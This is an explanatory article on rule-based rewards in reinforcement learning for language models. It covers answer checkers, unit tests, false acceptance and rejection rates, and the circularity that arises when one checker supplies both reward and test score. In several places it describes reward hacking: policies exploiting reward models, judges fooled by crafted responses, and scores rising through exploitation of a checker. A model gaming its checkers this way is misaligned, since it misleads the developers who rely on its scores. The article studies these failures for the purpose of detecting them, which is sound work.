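# Rule-based reward functions in reinforcement learning and their circularity with evaluation

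## How one program can serve as reward and as test

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scorer assigns a number to what it did, and the training procedure adjusts the system so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. When the system is a large language model, researchers call the model being trained the *policy* and the number the *reward*. The *target* is the quality the designer actually wants, such as correct mathematics, working software or sound medical advice. Training optimises the reward, so the target improves only to the extent that the two move together.

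For some years, the reward usually came from a second neural network, which developers trained to predict the responses people would prefer. Since late 2024, a simpler source has spread. This is the *checker*, a program that accepts, rejects or scores a response by fixed rules. It might compare a final answer with an answer key, or run a piece of code to see whether it works. Training with such a reward is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, Gupta and Joshi (2026) say RLVR is appealing because its reward takes little computation, needs no human annotation and has a reputation for being hard to game.

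The checker can also grade the finished model. In that role it is the *evaluation scorer*, which produces the test score that a developer reports. Using one program for both jobs is convenient and very common, but it makes the score harder to interpret because training has already optimized the policy to satisfy that program.

### One step of RLVR

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek-AI trained its reasoning models. Each training step started with 32 questions that had known answers. The model wrote 16 responses to each question, sampled with enough randomness that they differed, and a checker scored every response. For mathematics problems, the prompt included an instruction to put the final answer in a marked box. The checker compared the contents of the box with the reference answer and returned 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The reasoning before the box did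 not affect this score. DeepSeek-AI added a format reward of equal weight for enclosing the reasoning in designated tags.

The raw rewards need one more transformation. A success on a question that the policy almost always gets right is weak evidence about which responses to encourage, while a success on a question it usually fails is strong evidence. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm DeepSeek used, captures this by comparing each response only with the other responses to the same question. For a group of G responses with rewards r₁ to r_G, the *advantage* of response i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

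A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

If the checker accepts three responses in a group of eight, the mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375, and the standard deviation is √(0.375 × 0.625), about 0.484. Each accepted response therefore has an advantage of 0.625/0.484, about +1.29, and each rejected response has an advantage of −0.375/0.484, about −0.77. The update makes the accepted responses more probable and the rejected ones less probable, in proportion to these advantages. GRPO also clips the size of the change and penalizes the policy when it drifts far from a reference copy of itself.

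The weights shift with the difficulty of the question:

| Accepted, out of eight | Advantage if accepted | Advantage if rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 | 0 |

When every response in a group earns the same reward, as in the last row, the group gives no gradient, and the policy learns nothing from that question.

Suppose one of the three accepted responses is wrong. Its advantage is +1.29, the same as that of the two right ones. A checker without that error would have accepted only the two right responses, giving them advantages of +1.73 and the wrong one −0.58. The mistake therefore makes training reinforce the wrong response instead of discouraging it, and it also reduces the advantage of the right ones. The target does not appear in the formula. Gupta and Joshi conclude more generally that GRPO amplifies whatever the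 checker accepts, and real checkers do make mistakes, some of them often.

DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by running this loop for 10,400 steps. At 512 responses per step, the run produced more than five million responses, far too many for humans to grade. The model's accuracy on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run.

### Kinds of scorer

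Answer matching, as in the boxed mathematics problems, is the simplest check. It also works for multiple-choice questions, where the checker only compares a letter. For code, the checker usually runs a suite of unit tests, which run the program on prepared inputs and compare its outputs with the expected ones. DeepSeek used tests for both competition problems and bug fixes from real software projects.

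DeepSeek excluded mathematical proofs from its training data because it is difficult to determine whether a proof is correct. Proof checkers such as Lean avoid this difficulty by accepting only proofs written in a formal language, in which a computer can verify every step. Someone must first state the theorem correctly in that language.

Other tasks require the model to act, for example by using software tools to edit files or add entries to a database. A checker can then inspect the final state of the simulated environment and ignore what the model wrote. It might confirm, for instance, that the database contains the right booking and no others. Checks on text patterns are cruder. If a prompt requests a summary in XML with fewer than four sentences, a short script can verify both constraints without checking whether the summary is accurate.

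Where no such rule exists, developers use a *judge*, a language model that decides whether a response is correct or meets a criterion. The judge often works through a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria written for one prompt, and marks each criterion as met or not met. In the training loop, a judge takes a response and returns a number, as a checker does, but its verdict comes from a neural network with its own errors and biases.

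### Benchmarks and training environments

A benchmark, the standard instrument for testing a model, consists of tasks, a harness, and a rule for turning results into scores. The harness is the code that presents each task to the model, carries out any actions the model takes, and collects the result. An RLVR training environment has the same three parts. Prime Intellect, a company that runs a public registry of such environments called the Environments Hub, describes training environments and agent evaluations in its documentation as "basically the same thing" and complains that open-source projects nevertheless build them separately. The difference is that an evaluation reports the score in a table, while training uses it in the advantage formula.

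*Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) converted 30 benchmarks for AI agents to a common format. In this format, a task pairs an instruction with a starting state of the environment. One or more scorers examine what the agent did, and a scoring rule combines their results into a single verdict. Seventeen of the benchmarks use only scripts, four use only exact matching, six use only judges, and two use several kinds of scorer. Only one depends on human graders, so a training run could in principle call the scorers of the other 29 automatically, millions of times.

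A program that works as a test does not always work as a reward. One legal benchmark in the collection has 1,000 tasks with about 60 judged criteria each, and it counts a task as passed only if the response meets every criterion. Krsteski and colleagues found that rules of this sort can produce success rates near zero even when many individual criteria pass. That strictness is acceptable in a test, but it would make the rule close to useless as a reward, since nearly every group of responses would score all zeros and yield no gradient. A developer training on those tasks would probably reward the fraction of criteria met. The reward and the test would then share every criterion but use different scoring rules.

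Using the same program for training and evaluation saves a lot of work. A realistic agent environment is complex software with its own dependencies, and Prime Intellect notes that environments are often tied to one training system and hard to move to another. With a shared package format, a developer writes the tasks, tools and reward function once, and both training and evaluation programs can load them. Scoring rules alone can take considerable effort to write. DeepSeek collected 7,655 problems from two programming-contest sites whose official test cases were not public. It had a language model write programs to generate candidate tests, discarded the tests that known-correct submissions failed, and then selected tests that exposed known-incorrect submissions.

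Reusing the code also makes scoring consistent, which is the better argument for reuse. Krsteski and colleagues point out that the same model can score quite differently under two harnesses. According to Gupta and Joshi, the method of extracting the final answer can alone move a score on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, by up to ten points. A model that learned one answer format in training and met another in the test would lose marks for reasons unrelated to mathematics. Shared code removes that source of error, but it also removes the chance that a second, independently written program would catch the first one's mistakes, so a reported gain can become circular.

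### From BLEU to verifiable rewards

Training on the test metric is older than RLVR. In the mid-2010s, systems for translation and summarisation learned to predict the next word of a human-written reference text, but researchers evaluated them with metrics that compare whole texts, usually BLEU for translation and ROUGE for summaries. Both metrics count overlapping words and short word sequences. BLEU measures how much of the system's output also occurs in the reference, and ROUGE mainly measures how much of the reference occurs in the output. Neither can serve directly as an ordinary training objective, because the counts do not change smoothly as the model changes. Reinforcement learning does not require a reward that changes smoothly, so *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues, 2015) used BLEU and one version of ROUGE as rewards. The paper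 explained that these were the metrics used at test time, and presented the match as an advantage over earlier methods, which trained on one objective and tested on another.

The scores rose, but the text often did not improve. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) reported that refining models with reinforcement learning raised BLEU yet "barely improves the human impression" of the translations. That result is weak evidence on its own, because the gain in BLEU was only 0.81 points after the team combined several models, and human raters compared only 500 examples.

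The result was much clearer in summarisation. In *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017) trained one model conventionally, a second on ROUGE alone, and a third on a mixture of both objectives. They used ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that the summary shares with the reference in the same order. Human raters then scored summaries of 100 news articles from 1 to 10. The model trained on ROUGE alone had the best score on ROUGE-1, which counts single words, with 41.16 against 38.30 for conventional training. It also had the worst readability, with 4.18 against 6.76. One of its summaries ended in fragments such as "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races." and still outscored the more fluent version by 50.00 to 41.58. The mixed objective raised readability to 7.04 and kept part of the gain in ROUGE.

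*Answers Unite! Unsupervised Metrics for Reinforced Summarization Models* (Scialom, Lamprier and colleagues, 2019) reports the same pattern in a different model. Adding a ROUGE-L reward raised the model's ROUGE-L score from 37.44 to 41.60, but human ratings of readability fell from 7.07 to 2.14. The score on ROUGE-2, a closely related metric that counts matching pairs of words, also fell, from 17.78 to 16.30. Scialom and colleagues suggested that ROUGE's known weaknesses were "likely amplified when used both as evaluation and reward".

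These numbers do not carry straight over to mathematics, because ROUGE was a poor stand-in for the target even before anyone optimised it. On an earlier set of human ratings, Scialom and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.13 between ROUGE-L and readability. A match between a final number and an answer key is a far better stand-in. The summarisation results still show that when the same metric serves as reward and test, the score can rise while the output gets worse, and that in this case it took human readers to measure the decline.

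Researchers seem to have forgotten much of this experience when they moved on to reward models that learn from human preferences. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that evaluation metrics and reward models do the same job, and finds that less than 10% of the papers cited in each literature come from the other. Gehrmann believes this separation has led researchers to repeat old mistakes, such as building reward models that policies learn to game.

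Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the term RLVR in *Tülu 3*, an openly documented recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. They kept the existing procedure for learning from human feedback but replaced the reward model with a function that returns 10 if the response is verifiably correct and 0 if it is not. They trained with PPO, an older algorithm that uses a second network where GRPO uses the group average. They built the training data around three benchmarks: GSM8K, which contains school arithmetic problems; MATH; and IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions. The roughly 30,000 prompts came from the training portions of GSM8K and MATH and from new instructions that used IFEval's types of constraint. For the two mathematics sets, they placed the benchmark's standard worked examples before each training question, and for MATH the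 reward followed the evaluation's logic for extracting and comparing answers.

Scores on all three benchmarks improved, though Lambert and colleagues caution that the average across all their evaluations does not always rise with them. In their largest model, the RLVR stage raised the MATH score from 59.9 to 67.3, while the score on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, fell from 97.2 to 95.9. To guard against tuning the model to its own tests, they set aside a second group of benchmarks and did not look at those scores during development.

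Two months later, *DeepSeek-R1* made the method famous. DeepSeek chose rules over neural reward models for its reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit neural reward models during large-scale training. The model's 77.9% on AIME came from the same kind of check that had supplied the reward, a program that compares the boxed final answer with the key.

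## How rule-based checkers work and where they err

DeepSeek's mathematics reward compares a boxed answer with a reference answer. To do this, an answer checker (many papers call it a "verifier") has to find the answer in a long response, convert it to a form that a program can compare, and decide whether it equals the reference. An error at any of these steps can make the checker reject a correct answer.

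### Answer checkers

If a question's answer key contains 1/2, a policy might finish with "1/2", "0.5" or "one half", all of which are correct.

The checker first extracts the final answer by searching the response for a box, a pair of tags or a set phrase such as "the answer is". Math-Verify, a widely used open-source checker from Hugging Face, tries a list of patterns in order, from the most specific answer format to the loosest. When one pattern matches several times, it tries the last match first, according to a copy of its documentation on Ecosyste.ms. If the policy's response ends with "so the chance is one half" and no pattern covers that phrasing, the checker either finds no answer to compare or extracts some other number from the working. The response will then probably score 0, even if the mathematics is correct.

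The next step is normalisation. A simple checker strips spaces, dollar signs and typesetting commands, so that two ways of printing the same fraction become one string. A more sophisticated one uses an algebra library such as SymPy to parse the answer into a symbolic expression. It can parse "1/2" and "0.5" but generally not "one half", because the parser is designed for mathematical notation.

The last step is to compare the model's answer with the reference answer. If the reference is "1/2", a checker that compares strings rejects "0.5", even though it is correct. Numeric and symbolic comparisons both accept it. A symbolic comparison can also accept x(x + 1) as equal to x² + x, which a comparison of single numbers cannot do. The method can depend on which software is installed. In PyTorch's reinforcement learning library, the reward code for the MATH dataset compares answers symbolically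 if Math-Verify is available and otherwise compares plain strings, so two researchers running the same training script could give "0.5" different rewards.

Even a good symbolic checker can reject a correct answer because it compares expressions without the context of the question. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a problem that asks for an acute angle, where the checker rejected the model's answer of 45° because the key had π/4. Recognizing that the two are equal requires knowing that π/4 is in radians and 45° is in degrees.

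A checker that compares numbers needs a tolerance, since a policy may round 1/3 to 0.3333, but the tolerance can be too loose. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, tested a checker that ignored differences of up to one part in 10,000. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the reference was below 10,000, but accepted every such answer when the reference was 10,000 or more. The accepted answers would all be wrong for a counting problem.

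### Unit tests

A checker for code runs the program and tests only its outputs, so it does not need to recognise equivalent answers. A correct program passes whether it uses a loop or recursion, but an incorrect program also passes if its mistakes do not show on the test inputs.

One task in HumanEval, the programming benchmark, asks for a function that returns the common elements of two lists, sorted and without duplicates. ChatGPT wrote a program that sorted the elements and then converted them to a set, a data type that does not preserve order. The program passed because the elements happened to come out in order on the benchmark's inputs. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, exposed the mistake by adding more inputs.

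Tests can also reject correct code. The expected outputs usually come from a reference solution, and Gupta and Joshi report that 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions contain errors. A test may also use an input that the task description rules out, or require one convention where the description allows several.

### Two error rates

Two numbers describe how often a checker errs. The *false acceptance rate*, a, is the share of wrong responses that it accepts. The *false rejection rate*, r, is the share of right responses that it rejects. A response is right if it meets the designer's target, so both rates depend on that target. For example, accepting a response that reaches the correct number through faulty reasoning is a false acceptance if the target is sound reasoning, but not if the target is only the correct number.

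Let p be the policy's true success rate, the share of its responses that are right. The checker accepts a share 1 − r of the right responses and a share a of the wrong ones. Adding the two gives the acceptance rate:

acceptance rate = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)a = a + (1 − a − r)p = a + Jp

The acceptance rate rises by J = 1 − a − r points for each point of real improvement. Statisticians call J Youden's index. It equals 1 for a perfect checker. At J = 0 the checker accepts right and wrong responses equally often, so its score carries no information about p. When J is below zero, a better policy gets a worse score. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) accordingly predicts that RLVR improves accuracy only when J is above zero.

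Gupta and Joshi give both rates for two scorers on the MATH-500 problem set. A rule-based checker had r = 10.4% and no false acceptances, so its J was about 0.90. A judge had r = 16.2% and a = 33.6%, so its J was about 0.50. If those rates held for every policy, the formula would give these scores:

| True success rate | Checker accepts | Judge accepts | Share of the judge's acceptances that are right |
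|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.0% | 38.6% | 21.7% |
| 50% | 44.8% | 58.7% | 71.4% |
| 90% | 80.6% | 78.8% | 95.7% |

A policy that really improved by 80 points would gain about 72 points under the checker and only 40 under the judge. The last column is the judge's *precision*, which rises from 22% to 96% although the judge stays the same. Precision depends on how good the policy is, so it is not the same as 1 − *a*, and readers cannot work out *a* from studies that report only precision.

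Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive the same relation for a single response, whose expected reward is a plus J times its true reward. Their derivation requires that the chance of an error depend only on whether the response is right, not on its topic or wording. They acknowledge that real errors often violate this. The acceptance formula above does not need this assumption, because a and r are averages over a fixed set of responses. But rates measured on one policy may not hold for another, because a policy that starts writing its answers in a new format can change r even if the checker stays the same.

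A developer cannot infer a checker's error rates from its acceptance rate alone. An acceptance rate of 45% could come from a policy that is right 50% of the time and a checker with r = 10% and a = 0, or from a policy that is right 40% of the time and a checker with r = 0 and a = 8.3%. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, prove more broadly that what a developer can observe during RLVR is not, in general, enough to detect accepted errors. Detecting them requires someone to assess a sample of responses by other means.

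### Audits of answer checkers

Huang and colleagues did this for mathematics. They drew 1,000 problems from each of four training datasets and collected 8,000 responses from several models. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, labelled each answer as matching the reference or not. Two people also labelled a sample of 1,000, and their labels agreed closely with GPT-4o's (Cohen's kappa of 0.93, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then ran three popular checkers on the responses of one strong reasoning model, and repeated the test on a dataset of general science questions. They report *recall*, the share of correct responses that a checker accepts, which equals 1 − r.

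| Checker | Method | Recall, average of four mathematics sets | Recall, hardest mathematics set | Recall, general science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | mostly string matching | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | parses notation | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Math-Verify | parses notation | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

Precision was about 0.99 or higher in mathematics and at least 0.98 in science, so nearly everything the checkers accepted was right. But they also rejected between 7% and 14% of the right answers in mathematics and around half of them in science. The precision figures are uncertain because GPT-4o's labels are imperfect and can't reliably measure error rates much below 1%. Also, even when few of the accepted answers are wrong, a checker may accept a larger share of the wrong answers (a). On the hardest mathematics set, Math-Verify's precision was 0.988. If 80% of the responses there had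 been right, a would have been about 4%.

The checkers also did worse on stronger models. Recall averaged 0.92 for the two models that write long chains of reasoning and was higher for the weaker ones. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the problems that only strong models solve, which tend to have more complicated answers. If they are right, a leaderboard scored by such a checker will understate the lead of the best models.

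*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger audit, which covered only rejections. A reasoning model answered more than 250,000 mathematics problems four times each, and a common rule-based checker rejected 226,000 responses that had boxed answers. Two other language models re-examined these rejections, and both judged the response correct in 87,000 cases, or 38.5%. The researchers read 200 of those cases and found one mistake. The most common cause of the wrong rejections was natural language in either the answer or the key, followed by formatting and then by notation, such as an interval where the key had an inequality.

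The 38.5% figure is the share of rejections that were wrong, whereas r is the share of right answers that the checker rejected. The abstract of *TinyV* loosely describes the figure as a share of all responses, and Xin cites it as a false-negative rate. A rough calculation gives a much lower r. The model wrote about a million responses, so if the checker accepted the other 774,000 and was right to do so, r was 87,000 out of 861,000, or 10%. Some of those 774,000 must have lacked a box or been wrong, which would raise r somewhat. Still, 10% is close to what Huang and colleagues measured.

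Xin's audit needs no labels. It rewrites reference answers in ways that cannot change their meaning, such as adding a space or printing a fraction in another style, so any rejection of such a rewrite must be an error. Xin applied 43 transformations, a few of which deliberately changed the meaning, to 4,990 answers and collected 307,420 verdicts from four checker configurations. The configurations accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the equivalent rewrites. Two of them were different set-ups of Math-Verify, which accepted 53.8% and 79.9% and disagreed with each other on half of the rewrites.

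Under Math-Verify's default settings, whitespace and punctuation caused 93% of the failures. Both set-ups rejected the fraction 1/2 when a full stop followed it. A string normaliser derived from DeepSeek's earlier mathematics work also rejected about a quarter of conversions between fractions and decimals, such as "1/2" and "0.5".

That same normaliser nevertheless had the top score of 95.2%, partly because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it claims to handle. The normaliser rejected every rewritten set and every unreduced fraction, but those rejections did not count against it. If all four configurations were scored on the same 31,266 rewrites, their scores would range from about 42% to 87%, based on Xin's figures. These percentages do not estimate r for a real policy, because models do not produce each kind of rewrite in equal numbers. For example, a full stop inside an answer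 box is presumably rare. The percentages do show that readers need more information than "we used Math-Verify" to reproduce a score.

The same faults affect published evaluations. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports that the company re-scored all 3,751 models submitted to its public leaderboard after concluding that its mathematics scoring was broken.

### Audits of test suites

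Code checkers are usually audited by adding tests and counting how many accepted programs now fail. Liu and colleagues increased the average number of tests for HumanEval's 164 tasks from 9.6 to 764.1 per task. They used ChatGPT to generate some difficult inputs, then a program to alter these by simple rules, such as adding one to an integer or removing an item from a list. A reference solution provided the expected outputs. They also specified the conditions for valid inputs and discarded any that didn't meet them.

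They then re-scored 26 models on pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled programs passes. The largest drop in scores ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on k. Two open models that had scored no better than ChatGPT on the original tests beat it on the extended ones. All of these models date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't infer much about current systems from the size of the drop. But the weakness was in the tests, so it remains in any benchmark that still uses them.

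MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, has even fewer tests, at 3.1 per task. An extended version has 105.4. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) sampled programs from a small model before any reinforcement learning and found that 15.3% of those that passed the original tests failed the extra ones. This is again a share of accepted programs, so it corresponds to 1 minus precision, not to a. The failures were concentrated in certain tasks, and 173 of 250 training tasks had none.

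A program that fails an extra test may still be correct. Zhang then trained the model with the original tests as the reward and examined all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the extra tests. Only an estimated 47.6% were wrong, with an uncertainty range of 36% to 61%. In most of the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used invalid inputs, accepted only one convention or ran out of time. The estimate was 68.8% at first and fell as Zhang defined a wrong program more carefully. For two other small models, the figures were 45.4% and 62.8%. Counting every failure on the extra tests as a false acceptance would therefore have roughly doubled the count in the main experiment.

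Larger software tasks have weak tests too. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of bug fixes in real projects. On 28.5% of the sampled tasks, an automated search found a known-incorrect fix that passed the tests. This figure counts tasks where a search can find at least one gap in the tests, and an ordinary policy could hit those gaps much less often.

### Why the errors lean in opposite directions

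An answer key usually contains one form of one right answer. A checker that compares responses with the key accepts that form and anything else its equivalence rules cover. Right answers can take many forms, and rules written in advance will miss some. A wrong answer is accepted only if it happens to match the key or a rule is faulty, which rarely happens because there are so many possible numbers and formulas. The rate of accepting wrong answers, a, is therefore small, and the rate of rejecting right ones, r, is larger. Multiple-choice questions are different because a guess among four options matches the key a quarter of the time.

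A program is accepted unless it fails a test. If the tests are sound, a correct program passes all of them, so r is near zero. The wrong programs that pass are those whose mistakes nobody thought to test for, and these make up a. Adding tests can only lower a, but it may raise r if a new test is faulty. With each equivalence rule added to an answer checker, by contrast, r can only fall and a can only rise. Xin's overgenerous tolerance is one such rule.

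Checks of a proxy property, such as the number of sentences in a summary, behave like a very short test suite. Formal proof has a similar problem when the formal statement does not express what its author meant. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of five Lean benchmarks that found some statements with no real content, which inflate scores, and others that nobody could prove, which lower them.

The pattern has exceptions. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, a language model wrote replacement tests for faulty coding tasks, and 61.9% of the time the tests were defective and rejected the reference fix. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends on what a checker tests and who built it, and that the type of checker predicts it poorly.

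### A judge as a fallback

Since answer checkers err mostly by rejecting, an obvious repair is to give rejected responses a second hearing. In a hybrid scheme, the rule-based checker goes first and its acceptances stand. A judge sees only the rejections and can overturn them. Suppose that it accepts a share s of the right responses among them and a share f of the wrong ones. The new error rates are:

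r′ = r(1 − s)

a′ = a + (1 − a)f

A judge that rechecks only the answers the rules reject cannot increase false rejections or reduce false acceptances. It changes J, the true acceptance rate minus the false acceptance rate, by rs − (1 − a)f. Here r and a are the rules' false rejection and false acceptance rates, s is the share of wrongly rejected answers that the judge accepts, and f is the share of correctly rejected answers that it accepts. The judge therefore raises J only if f is below rs/(1 − a), a limit that falls as the rules' error rates fall. If r = 10%, a = 0 and s = 50%, f must be below 5%.

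Huang and colleagues measured how recall and precision changed when a small reasoning model served as the judge after the rules. On one mathematics dataset, recall rose from 0.935 to 0.968 and precision fell from 0.995 to 0.986. On the hardest dataset, recall rose from 0.877 to 0.903, but precision fell from 0.988 to 0.954, which means the share of accepted answers that were wrong nearly quadrupled. A judge of similar size that other researchers had trained specifically to check answers reached a recall of 0.976 and a precision of 0.980 on that dataset. Running the rules first also helped. Without them, the small reasoning model had a recall of only about 0.77 on the first dataset, because its reasoning sometimes led it to reject plainly correct answers.

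The fallback seems to make a better reward, at least in short runs. When Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model, its average score over six mathematics benchmarks was 55.0 with Math-Verify alone and 57.3 with the small judge as a fallback, though adding the judge increased training time by 25.7%. In general science, where the rules reject about half of the right answers, training with a hybrid of rules and the specialised judge gave a score of 45.0 on a hard science benchmark, compared with 41.4 for rules alone. Xu and colleagues built a similar fallback judge called TinyV. Gupta and Joshi report that it added 2.6 to 2.8 points and made each training step 6% longer, but Xu and colleagues did not report how often it accepts wrong answers.

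That omission matters because judges can accept responses that should never pass, an error that rules mostly avoid. Huang and colleagues wrote 13 types of such responses and tested a range of judges on them. One judge specialised in mathematics accepted 77.9% of the responses of one type. Larger models were usually more resistant, but the design of the judge made more difference. On the main types, two judges that give a verdict without first writing out their reasoning accepted at most 1.1% of responses. A static test like the one in the previous paragraphs does not detect this weakness because it uses ordinary responses, while a policy in training may learn to produce the unusual ones.

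Cai and colleagues use the judge only to estimate r. During training, it re-examines a random sample of the responses that the checker rejected. Suppose the checker accepts 600 of 1,000 responses and rejects 400. The judge re-examines 40 of the rejections and overturns 6, which scales up to 60 for the full 400. The estimate of r is then 60/660, or about 9%, and the training procedure adjusts its updates to account for it. The estimate assumes that the checker's acceptances are all correct, and it will be too high if the judge accepts wrong answers. But the judge's verdict on a single response no longer decides that response's reward, so a policy gains much less from responses that mislead the judge.

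## What it means for training and evaluation to share criteria

When a developer uses the same checker for reward and evaluation, its errors affect both. If the checker accepts a wrong response, the policy learns to repeat that response, and the evaluation then counts it as correct. Wan, Yue and colleagues (2026) point out in *No Free Checker*, a survey of roughly 150 scorers for robot policies, that one error can affect both the reward and the reported ranking, and that it looks like a correct result in both.

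A reported gain is *circular* when training optimised the criteria that the evaluation scorer applies or the errors it makes. Let T(y) be 1 if response y meets the target and 0 if it does not. Let R(y) be the verdict that supplied the reward and E(y) the evaluation scorer's verdict. R and E each make an error on any response where they differ from T, and circularity is the overlap between the two sets of responses on which they err. It is complete when R and E are the same program, and there is none when they never err on the same response. A criterion that omits part of the target also causes errors, because the scorer then accepts responses that miss that part.

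Another definition of independence is causal. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), which studies training on random rewards, describes a thought experiment in which the same training procedure runs twice with the same random draws but different checkers. If the checker supplies neither inputs nor decisions to training, training proceeds identically in both runs, so the checker can record correctness without influencing the policy. This is a good test for hidden connections, such as a developer using the benchmark's own checker to decide when to stop training, but it is not sufficient. A developer could train on one checker and evaluate with an exact copy of it. Replacing the copy would not change the training run, yet the copy would repeat every error of the original.

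When evaluation is circular, a gain can be real even though the score is a poor guide to how good the systems are or which is best. Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, give an example from TREC, a long-running series of evaluations for search systems. They reordered each system's results with Umbrela, a tool in which a language model rates how relevant a document is to a query. The reordering improved the results according to human relevance labels. But when Umbrela also graded the reordered results, twelve systems scored above 0.95 on a standard measure of ranking quality, compared with 0.68 to 0.72 under human labels. Umbrela and the human assessors also disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering.

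### Two gains with the same score

Suppose that 40% of a policy's responses are right, and that its checker accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 10% of right ones. The acceptance formula gives a score of 0.40 × 0.90 + 0.60 × 0.05, or 39%. After training, the same checker gives a score of 56%. Several different outcomes would produce that score. In the table, the second checker's error rates stay at 5% and 10%.

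| | True success | Shared checker's false acceptance | Shared checker's score | Second checker's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 5% | 39% | 39% |
| Real gain | 60% | 5% | 56% | 56% |
| Half of each | 50% | 22% | 56% | 47.5% |
| Exploitation only | 40% | 33.3% | 56% | 39% |
| Decline | 30% | 41.4% | 56% | 30.5% |

The shared checker accepts 56 of 100 responses in every row after the first. If the model has really improved, 54 of those are right and 2 are wrong, but if it has only exploited the checker, 36 are right and 20 are wrong. Adding test questions would not distinguish these cases, because it would only make the 56% estimate more precise.

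The change in the score splits exactly into three parts. Using 0 for before training and 1 for after:

S₁ − S₀ = J₀(p₁ − p₀) + (1 − p₁)(a₁ − a₀) − p₁(r₁ − r₀)

The first part is progress on the target, scaled by the checker's original Youden index. The second comes from a change in false acceptance, and the third from a change in false rejection. A real gain of 20 points contributes 0.85 × 20 = 17 points. In the exploitation row, the second part contributes the same 17 points (0.60 × 28.3). Because S₁ − S₀ is the sum of all three parts, a developer who reports only that difference doesn't show how much of it is progress on the target.

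The false acceptance rate can rise from 5% to 33.3% without any change to the checker, because the rate is an average over the wrong responses that the policy produces, and training changes which ones it produces. *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) reports this kind of drift for image generators. As training moved the policy away from its starting point, a frozen judge's scores agreed less and less with those of an outside panel. Updating the judge on its own labels between rounds restored the agreement only briefly, and the judge's peak correlation with the panel fell from 0.50 to 0.19 over five rounds.

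Real gains and exploitation can also occur together, as in the third row. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats this as the normal case and uses a reference panel of judges to separate the two. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) similarly argue for measuring the policy's capability and the accuracy of the feedback it receives separately. They warn that policies and evaluators may adapt to each other while performance under independent criteria stagnates or declines.

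The second checker is informative only because its errors did not change with the first checker's. If there had been no real gain, but the second checker had also accepted half of the wrong responses that the first newly accepted, its false acceptance rate would have risen to about 19.2% and its score to 47.5%. A fully independent checker would give the same score if half the gain were real. When a second scorer confirms only part of a gain, the result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much the two scorers have in common.

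### What training and evaluation can have in common

| Common element | Example | What a gain may reflect besides progress |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Test questions appear in the training data | Memorised answers |
| Task templates | The test has new numbers in the same kind of word problem | Skill at that kind of problem only |
| Criteria | Two different scripts both count sentences and ignore accuracy | Short summaries that are wrong |
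| Checker's code | One script supplies the reward and the test score | The script's bugs |
| Judge model | One language model applies two different rubrics | That model's preferences |
| Designers' idea of a good answer | Two teams write separate tests, and neither thinks of security | A blind spot common to both teams |

Held-out items remove only the overlap in the first row, which developers often check for carefully. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a comparison of 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test instances from 12 groups of benchmarks, including MATH-500 and AIME, to find exact copies, near-duplicates and problems with the same meaning. The comparison left out reference answers and private scoring criteria, which is reasonable when the aim is to find copied problems. But even if such a check finds nothing, there could be any amount of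 overlap in the other five rows.

Templates are harder to separate, and complete separation is not always desirable. *GDPevo* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn from experience on business tasks, puts five training tasks and five test tasks in each of 24 simulated business settings. The paper notes that if the training tasks demonstrate the test procedure directly, an improvement may only reflect reuse of the template. If the training tasks are unrelated to the test tasks, a lack of improvement means little, because the agent had nothing useful to learn from. *GDPevo* therefore specifies in advance what should carry over from training and what should change.

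Two scorers that apply the same criteria with different code have the same omissions but not necessarily the same bugs. Lambert and colleagues wrote new training prompts for Tülu 3 using IFEval's types of constraint, so even a new implementation of IFEval would have tested the criteria used in the reward. Bugs in shared code distort the evaluation only where the test items trigger them. The checker that Xin tested accepted answers that were off by one when the reference was 10,000 or more. A policy trained with that checker could learn to make off-by-one errors in large counts, but the same bug could not inflate its score on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000.

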